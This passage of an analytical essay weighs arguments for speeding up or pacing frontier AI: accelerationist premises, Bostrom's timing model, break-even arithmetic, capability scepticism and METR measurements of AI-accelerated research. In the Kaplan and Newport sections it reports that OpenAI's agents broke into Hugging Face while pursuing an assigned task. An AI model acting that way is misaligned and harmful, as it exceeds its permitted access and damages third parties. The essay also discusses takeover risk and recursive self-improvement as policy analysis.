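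Entropy production is also a poor measure of anything people care about. A forest fire produces entropy much faster than a forest does. An AI that killed everyone and covered the Earth in power stations might do better by premise 1 than human civilisation has. Verdon and bayeslord partly accept this, since they have no special loyalty to biological life and expect intelligence to move to other materials. They want these successors to be conscious and claim that conscious minds will outcompete "zombie" ones. They have no evidence that this holds for machines, and even if it does, it would not protect humans.

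Premise 4 doesn't depend on the physics, and it is the best part of the argument. Verdon and bayeslord argue that officials steer a chaotic society with crude models and incomplete information, while competing firms try many things and keep what works. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population adapts faster when its members vary more in fitness. Their argument is a serious objection to a licensing office that would choose one approach for everybody. But a population can adapt after a failure only if some of its members survive. Supporters of pacing fear an accident that would leave no survivors, and more variety among developers would create more chances for such an accident.

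### The argument from lives lost

In Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the moral claim is much simpler. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he writes, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". As premises:

1. AI will prevent many deaths, for example from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.
2. If governments slow AI, some people will die who would otherwise have lived.
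3. Whoever causes such a delay is as responsible for these deaths as a killer would be.
4. AI developed at full speed will not itself cause more deaths than the extra speed prevents.
5. Therefore nobody should slow AI.

Andreessen doesn't state premise 4 in this passage, but the argument fails without it. Most advocates of pacing accept premise 1. In the same essay that called for slowing frontier AI development, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years (quoted in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). So Amodei and Andreessen disagree about premise 4.

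Premise 3 makes the argument sound stronger than it is. If holding back a technology that saves lives is murder, then releasing one that kills people must be murder too, and someone still has to compare the number of deaths from each. The premise also implies that ordinary drug trials are murder, because they delay good treatments as well as stopping harmful ones. Without premise 3, the argument makes the more modest and much better claim that delay leads to deaths, and that anyone who proposes it should show that its benefits outweigh them.

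Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates, while the rest goes to everyone else. Companies tend to do too little of an activity when other people get most of the benefit. This positive externality would be a good reason to subsidise AI if other people didn't also bear most of the possible harm. Since they do, the 2% figure can't show on its own whether companies are moving too slowly or too fast.

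### The argument from inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers may delay it, but the water reaches the bottom. Their company, Mechanize, wants to automate the whole economy. They reason roughly as follows:

1. Inventions appear soon after they become possible, whoever makes them.
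2. Nobody manages to forgo a technology for long if it offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute.
3. AI that can fully replace human workers is such a technology.
4. Therefore it will arrive whatever governments do.
5. Its benefits, including medical cures, will far exceed its costs.
6. Therefore people should hasten it.

They support premise 1 with cases of simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They support premise 2 with nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to limit them, and encryption software, which spread worldwide in the 1990s despite US government attempts to restrict it. They dismiss nuclear power as a counterexample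 because coal and gas can replace it. They say human cloning, which looks like a better counterexample, would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, disputes the historical evidence. He points out that peoples in Mesoamerica knew about the wheel and put it on toys, yet didn't use it for transport. Renewable energy became competitive because governments and investors supported it through years when it was not. Drago also objects that the thesis is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people did without must not have offered a decisive advantage. This is a fair criticism of premise 2 as it stands. Barnett and colleagues could answer it by saying beforehand which technologies count as decisive, and full automation would surely be on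 the list. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit adds that the argument assumes humanity won't become better at acting together, though it may.

A bigger problem for the argument is that, even if premises 1 to 4 are all true, the evidence for inevitability is compatible with all the delay Amodei wants. Barnett and colleagues concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", and pacing requires only delay. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. That two-year gap occurred without anyone trying to cause it, and Amodei thinks that even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

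Inevitability also does not show that a thing is good. *The inevitability fetish* separates three claims that people tend to merge: that nobody can stop AI, that nobody should, and that everyone should speed it up. People go to great lengths to postpone death, even though it is inevitable. Step 6 therefore depends entirely on premise 5, which is a claim about costs and benefits. The inevitability argument works better against a permanent ban, or against one country acting alone while a rival such as China continues.

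### Bostrom's timing model

A proper comparison of costs and benefits has to include the risk that AI kills everyone, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) includes it. The paper surprised many readers because Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had done much to make people worry about that risk. He now compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Never building it isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

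He counts only the interests of people who already exist. In his simplest model they have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they can expect about 1,400 more years, since death would then come mainly from accidents and violence. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of disaster, building it now gives a longer expected life than never building it if

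(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit drops to 33%.

That choice is artificial because people could also build it later, after making it safer. So Bostrom lets the risk fall by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying of other causes. Some of the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

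| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

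The longest waits come when safety research is slow but not hopeless. If it is very fast, the danger soon passes, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting is pointless. The results follow from a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and k is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom takes m₀ as 1/40 and m₁ as 1/1,400. (For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, his paper prints a wait of 14.3 years, apparently by mistake, since the rule gives the 31.4 years shown above.) If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, k is about 0.105 and P is about 19%. Someone who started at 20% would therefore wait only a few months and then accept nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

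This result depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom's rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual figure is about 0.7% (about 60 million out of 8.2 billion). His rate gives a realistic average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive will die decades from now. It therefore makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be. With the actual rate in the formula, P falls from 19% to about 6%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to nearly twelve years.

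Bostrom tries several other refinements. People may value years in the distant future less, or prefer a safe 40 years to a gamble on 1,400, and both usually lengthen the wait. If life after superintelligence would also be much better, the wait is usually shorter. Old, sick and poor people have more to gain and less to lose, so they should want superintelligence sooner than young, comfortable people.

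His most useful refinement is that, in many of the scenarios he considers, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and then wait between a few months and a few years before deploying it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before superintelligence is possible, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use it to help with safety work, so he expects a burst of safety progress that later fades.

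Amodei changed his mind about a pause for much the same reason. Someone who accepts Bostrom's model could therefore support pacing in 2026 if they believed the useful stage had begun. In another version of the model, safety tests reveal how dangerous a system is, and the best policy is to launch early after good results and late after bad ones. This version supports mandatory testing better than it supports leaving developers alone, provided someone is willing to act on a bad result.

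Bostrom doesn't recommend any particular law. He warns that a government-imposed pause might come too early, drive the work into secret military projects, or become permanent. Chips and algorithms might also improve during the pause, making AI advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. He finds a voluntary pause by the leading developer more attractive, because it would end when a competitor caught up, but he notes that current leads are only a few months.

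The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model ignores future generations, whom many living people care about. In earlier work, Bostrom himself found that very long delays could be worthwhile if future people counted and the delays made extinction less likely. In Bostrom's defence, governments seldom give much weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, so his narrower view is closer to how they make policy.

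Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would risk their lives for a chance of living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. The demand for consent is harder to answer, because launching superintelligence would put healthy people in a danger that someone else had created. A dying patient might reply that nobody asked for her consent to a delay either, but the delay would leave her with the illness she already had.

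### A break-even calculation

The cost of delay can be estimated without assuming that anyone will live for 1,400 years. Suppose AI could prevent half of the 60 million deaths that occur each year. If a policy holds back all its benefits by one year, 30 million people die who would have lived. Counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than

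30 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37%

or 0.37 percentage points. A fall from 5% to 4.6% would be enough. The threshold changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Deaths caused by a one-year delay | Fall in extinction risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI prevents half of deaths | 30 million | 0.37 |
| AI prevents all deaths | 60 million | 0.73 |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 6 million | 0.07 |
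| AI prevents half, and 100 trillion future people count | 30 million | 0.00003 |

The threshold also depends on how much longer the rescued people live. If each gains ten years, while everyone would lose an average of 40 to extinction, a delay loses 300 million years of life, compared with 328 billion for extinction. The threshold then drops to about 0.09 percentage points. If everyone would instead live for centuries, as Bostrom supposes, it returns to 0.37.

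The other half of the comparison is how much safety a year buys. This is roughly the initial risk multiplied by the share of it that a year of research removes, again in percentage points:

| Share of risk removed in a year | Initial risk 1% | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 |

A one-year delay is worthwhile in the five cells above 0.37. If only living people count, the threshold varies by a factor of about ten depending on the assumptions about medicine, while the figures in this table vary by a factor of a thousand. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how dangerous AI is and how well people would use the extra time. Estimates of both are very uncertain, and a badly designed delay could increase the risk. For anyone who also counts future generations, almost any delay that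 reliably reduced the risk would be worthwhile.

Actual pacing proposals may also do less harm than the calculation assumes. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the point at which AI rapidly improves itself by about a year. Companies could use the freed computing power for safety research and for serving customers. In one illustration, the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Hospitals and drug companies could then get more use out of existing models while they waited for better ones. Larsen and Dean think one year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more lasting.

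Anthropic has started with much shorter delays. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it has put off part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). If six weeks at one company held back the whole world's medical progress by six weeks, about 3.5 million lives would be lost under the assumptions above, and the delay would need to reduce extinction risk by 0.04 percentage points to offset that loss. The actual loss is surely far smaller, and the delay probably adds little safety, because other companies continue and existing models remain available.

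### How quickly the benefits could arrive

The assumption that AI could prevent half of all deaths is very optimistic for the next few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs. In September 2026, the company gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The company says this is the first Phase 3 trial of a drug found with generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

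In November OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, a task usually done by specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found signs that proteins based on the designs attached to all five chosen targets, though specialised models helped produce and select the proteins. UA.News reported that about 11% of the designs worked. This is impressive progress, but to become a medicine, a protein must also reach the right part of the body without doing harm there, and researchers can learn whether it does only by testing it in animals and people.

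After a drug is approved, someone still has to manufacture it and get it to patients. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, although doctors have had antibiotics that cure it since the mid-twentieth century. Bostrom himself thinks AI short of superintelligence is unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because treatments need long trials and then more time to reach the whole world.

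Delaying AI can do serious harm even if cures take a long time to test. If every cure takes ten years to test, a year's delay in discovering it still means that patients get it a year later, so the harm is just as large but further off. Delay does much less harm when trial capacity is the bottleneck. If hospitals can test 100 drugs a year and researchers already have 1,000 good candidates waiting, slower discovery won't hold up any patient's treatment until the queue runs out. Faster trials and more factories would then save more lives than faster AI, and governments could provide both without taking a position on pacing. A superintelligence might find ways round these limits, for example by predicting a drug's effects well enough to make trials shorter, but that would bring the benefits and the most serious dangers at around the same time.

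### Why progress raises both sides of the account

Each new scientific result from AI supports Andreessen's premise 1 but weakens his premise 4. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that the understanding that makes technology useful also makes it dangerous. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". One of Nielsen's examples is ordinary biological research on mousepox, in which scientists accidentally made the virus far deadlier. There are fears that someone could use the same method on smallpox.

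Suppose a more capable generation of AI could prevent all deaths instead of half, but also doubles the risk of extinction from 5% to 10%. In the break-even calculation, the reduction in risk needed to justify a one-year delay rises from 0.37 to 0.73 percentage points. If a year of research still removes a tenth of the risk, the reduction it achieves also doubles, from 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The delay therefore remains worthwhile. A delay that wasn't worthwhile before wouldn't become so either, because the required and achieved reductions both double.

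Greater capability therefore makes the choice between speed and delay more important, but it can favour either. It favours speed if the benefits grow faster than the danger, or if better AI makes safety research so productive that a short wait is enough, and delay if the danger grows faster, or if existing models can already deliver most of the medical benefit.

### Accelerationists who would slow down

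Some people share the accelerationists' hopes but have drawn the opposite conclusion about pacing. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out d/acc, or defensive acceleration, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to speed up the technologies that help defenders most, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, without giving anyone central control. In a follow-up in January 2025, he favoured legal liability as a first step. If that proved too weak, he suggested building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, which is a stronger intervention than anything in the American or European laws on frontier AI.

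Buterin's plan depends on advancing defence without also advancing offence. This is possible with air filters, which don't help anyone make a disease. It is much harder with general-purpose models, since a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them. Buterin seems to concede this by proposing an emergency brake.

The writer Venkatesh Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that pacing AI development would make it faster overall. He sums this up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying about doing things carefully to get them done sooner. This could be true of AI if an accident would provoke a long ban. Suppose unrestrained development has a 10% chance of causing a disaster after which governments stop the work for ten years, so that the expected delay is one year. Pacing that delayed the work by six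 months and removed most of that danger would bring the benefits sooner on average. An accelerationist could accept this argument without giving any weight to human extinction, but would have to believe that the pacing would end on time.

The two sides may not disagree much about the right speed. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observes that critics of the July statement want AI to go "fast", but the pace they imagine, though extremely quick by historical standards, is well below what the signatories fear. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing a speed, which could mean going faster when security is good and slower when institutions can't cope. He adds that nobody has yet settled how to do this in practice. Until someone does, accelerationists have good reason to ask who would set the speed and what would make them raise it again.

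## The claim that AI will not reach dangerous capability, and measured progress

Accelerationists and supporters of pacing both expect AI to become enormously powerful, and capability sceptics doubt it. If the sceptics are right, AI will neither cure most diseases nor kill everyone. Their argument against intervention runs like this:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe only with abilities that today's systems lack, such as reliable reasoning, long-range planning and original research.
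2. The methods that companies now use can't supply those abilities.
3. Nobody is close to finding methods that can.
4. Rules against a danger that isn't coming impose costs and protect nobody.
5. Therefore governments should not restrict frontier AI because of such dangers.

The argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 3, which measurement can test. To hold premise 4, a sceptic must also be very sure that dangerous AI will not arrive soon. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of dangerous AI within five years should still want inexpensive precautions, such as published safety plans. Sceptics defend premises 2 and 3 in different ways, and several of the best known want more regulation.

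### The limits of language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks large language models can't lead to human-level intelligence. These models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. LeCun argues that text contains too little of what a child or a cat learns by seeing and touching things, and he would rather build systems that learn to predict events in the physical world.

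He also has a mathematical argument. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time. If each piece has a probability e of sending the answer off course for good, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of an error in each piece, is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 pieces is fully correct 37% of the time and one of 5,000 pieces less than 1% of the time, so attempts at long tasks would almost always fail.

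The formula assumes that e is fixed and that the model never recovers from a mistake. A model that corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.01%, so it can write ten times as much before its success rate falls to 37%. Since 2024, companies have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Models trained this way often check their own work, and the formula can't be used to predict how much this will reduce their errors.

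The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks are good at recognising patterns but don't apply abstract rules reliably, so they fail on cases unlike those in their training. He has long argued for combining them with the explicit rules of ordinary software. Language models now run code, search databases and use programs that check proofs, and in 2025 Marcus claimed that such tools had vindicated him. He may be right, but that would weaken the case against regulation, because a law on frontier AI covers whatever the companies build. If a language model with tools can do what one without them can't, premise 2 is false of the systems the law covers.

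LeCun and Marcus draw opposite conclusions about policy. LeCun wants governments to regulate uses of AI and leave research and development alone. Marcus told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that AI needed an international agency and safety reviews before wide release, somewhat like those for medicines. He rejects premise 1 because he thinks careless companies can do a lot of harm with unreliable AI.

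### Superintelligence as science fiction

Other sceptics say that superintelligence is science fiction. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk, calls the computer that takes over the world "a staple scifi trope". The talk opens with the physicists of 1945, who had to work out whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. They could answer confidently because they understood the reactions involved. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that would allow such a calculation for AI, which is a reason to doubt both confident dismissals and confident predictions of doom.

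In the September 2026 essay *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible. He thinks it would take "many, many key technical innovations" and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. A reader replied that early in the year the best models had scored about 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult test of reasoning without language, and that models had since solved it. This suggests that missing abilities can appear quickly, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is near.

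Newport nevertheless calls for intervention. He blames the Hugging Face break-in on reckless experiments by people who think they are racing to build the most important technology in history. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carry on as they are, and he no longer trusts them to reform themselves.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, makes a longer case in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in July 2026. He argues that intelligence is a judgement, like beauty, rather than a quantity in which machines could overtake people. He expects self-improvement to level off, as other processes do. For example, a programmer can repeatedly make a web browser ten times faster but can never make it fetch a page before the user asks. He also thinks computers have only the goals people give them.

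His point about intelligence is reasonable, but a model that can break into power stations is dangerous however psychologists define intelligence. The browser example shows that improvement has a limit, but not that the limit is near human ability. On goals, Kaplan notes that OpenAI's agents were still working on their assigned task when they broke into Hugging Face, but that is little reassurance to anyone whose systems they attack.

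Kaplan, a sceptic about superintelligence, opposes banning it because no test separates it from other AI and large data centres have many uses. But he makes it a priority to develop independent experts who can "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems. A duty to get approval is close to licensing and goes further than the Californian or New York law.

### Doubts about self-improvement

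Many predictions of superintelligence rely on recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that this is pure speculation. She says nobody knows which operations a machine would need to carry out to build something smarter than people, because anyone who knew would already have built it. She concludes that there is no rational basis for concern.

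Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that Hattiangadi's argument would apply to every technology that doesn't exist yet. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By her reasoning, Rutherford was right to dismiss atomic power, and the 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons had no rational basis.

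Her argument also misdescribes how developers make AI. They set up a training process that produces the operations a language model uses to translate French or play chess, rather than writing those operations themselves. People can therefore build a system with an ability they couldn't have specified, so the gap in their knowledge is weak evidence that they will fail.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who foresaw the fall in the price of solar power, makes a much better objection because it is quantitative. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

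A simple example shows what he means. Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each generation after that needs 50% more work than the one before. If each new generation makes research 20% faster, the following one takes

12 × 1.5 / 1.2 = 15 months

and progress slows down even though AI is helping. If each generation instead doubles the speed of research, the following one takes 9 months, and the one after that less than 7. The waits shrink so quickly that any number of generations would fit into four years. In reality, a shortage of chips or the time needed for experiments would stop this at some point. Whether self-improvement runs away therefore depends on two rates, how much AI speeds up research and how fast research gets harder, and Naam admits that better data could prove him wrong.

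In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) doubts that this is the right question for AI safety. An AI that reaches a dangerous level through steady progress is as dangerous as one that gets there overnight, though people would have longer to prepare.

### Sceptical predictions and their outcomes

Some sceptics have made predictions specific enough to check. LeCun gave one on Lex Fridman's podcast, and Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet. The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet with Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) gives another example, from a tournament for superforecasters, who have a record of successful prediction.

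| Date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | LeCun: no model trained on text, however powerful, will learn that pushing a table also moves the things on it | Chatbots could explain this by early 2023 |
| March 2022 | Marcus: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | GPT-4 followed a year later, and progress has since become faster |
| May 2022 | Marcus: in 2029, AI still won't be able to turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check | Not yet due, but AI wrote very long computer-checked proofs in 2026 |
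| 2022 | Superforecasters: a 2.3% chance that AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | It did so in July 2025 |
| January 2023 | Caplan: no AI will get A grades on five of six of his exams by 2029 | GPT-4 got an A on a midterm within three months |
| March 2024 | Marcus: no GPT-5, or a disappointing one, and no massive advance by the end of the year | GPT-5 came in August 2025, but OpenAI's first reasoning model came in September 2024 |

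The sceptics did badly when they named something AI could not do, but better when they predicted that a company would fall short by a given date. Marcus was right that GPT-5 would not arrive in 2024, but arguably wrong that the year would bring no massive advance, because the reasoning models released that autumn began a period of rapid progress.

A list like this is biased, since people remember and retell bold mistakes. Enthusiasts have made many mistakes too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years. The list is enough to show that claims about what AI can't do have been unreliable, but that doesn't prove the next such claim is false.

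### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has the most widely used measure of progress. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long a human expert takes over each task. They then give the tasks to a model and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In its usual form the curve is

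P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks but only 20% of 16-hour tasks. The hours are always human hours, and a model may finish much sooner.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

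At that rate a year contains 12/3.6, or 3.3, doublings, and horizons grow by a factor of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

so the 27 hours of November 2026 would become about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, a year later. The result depends on which past trend continues:

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's latest estimate | 10 times | about 270 hours |
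| 4.3 months | From 2023, on METR's older tasks | 7 times | about 190 hours |
| 7 months | From 2019 | 3.3 times | about 90 hours |

Even the slowest trend leads to tasks of more than two working weeks.

The horizon is quite uncertain. METR's older set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and by January relatively few were left that the newest models couldn't do. METR (2026) reported that reasonable changes to the curve could lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours.

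But an error in today's horizon has only a small effect on when AI will reach longer ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Systematic errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's horizons are 2.3 times too long and the doubling time is 3.6 months, AI will reach any given horizon about four months later than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the doubling time.

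The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress less impressive, but it doesn't account for the growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed the easier range by then.

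Extrapolation could also fail if whatever drives the trend runs out. Companies have moved a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, and they can't keep raising that share once it is most of the total. Cotra's forecasts show how hard this is to judge. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. The horizon measured in November, on different tasks, was 27 hours, close to her January forecast.

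The most important doubt is whether progress on tasks that a computer can mark extends to other tasks. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be marked this way, and METR's tasks are mostly of this kind. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Automatic marking can also be misleading. In METR (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests for 38% of a set of real programming jobs, but when people reviewed a sample of its work by hand, none was good enough to use as it stood.

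### Famous proofs and expert exams

Prior exposure doesn't explain the models' results on mathematical problems that nobody had solved, though a sceptic could say that software tasks resemble code the models have already seen.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. He guided the approach, though he says Claude far outpaced him towards the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Williams notes that the hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, and that AI had already produced a computer-checked solution to another earlier in the year.

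OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. The result implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement of something, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method can do it unless a huge class of seemingly intractable problems is also easy. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof invents a completely new construction. This is strong evidence against the view that language models can only rearrange what people have written.

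Such proofs refute many claims about limits in principle, but mathematics suits AI unusually well. A proof checker catches every mistake and takes very little compute, so a model can try an enormous number of approaches and keep the one that works. Someone planning an epidemic or running a company gets no such feedback, though a hacker does, because a break-in either succeeds or fails.

Scores on expert exams have risen almost as sharply. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, which specialists wrote because models had mastered the older tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), published in January 2025, reported that the best model scored 8% on the full set. *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* (McKenna, 2025) reported the score reached a month later by OpenAI's deep research tool, which can search the web.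 Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%, also with tools. Tools explain part of the rise from 8%, but adding them does not explain the rise from 26% to 74.2%, because both of those scores used tools. An exam still measures answers to questions that somebody else has chosen and already knows how to mark, and Kaplan makes the same point about lawyers, who don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

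### How much AI speeds up AI research

Naam's objection to runaway self-improvement depends on how much AI helps researchers, which METR has tried to measure at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the question between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 people and studied employee surveys, records of computing power and staffing, and test scores for released and unreleased models.

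METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). They found this figure to be five months ahead of AI 2027, their well-known scenario about rapid AI self-improvement.

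Estimates varied widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the test scores were analysed, and adding other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI is a useful tool for researchers, while at 3, four months bring as much progress as a year used to.

Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, because the material could help other developers go faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say where the redactions mattered, which is better than a company's own word but much less than a result that others can reproduce. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis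 of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration can continue. He notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed.

Still, METR does not seem to have found what it hoped or expected. Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

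In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as its best earlier rate, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), who didn't work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that she thinks Anthropic already has.

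These findings contradict Naam's claim in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but they do not refute his main argument. If AI has doubled the pace of research once, the pace might double again or settle at the new level, depending on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but that is a prediction about the loop, which has not yet been measured.

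### Research that no computer can mark

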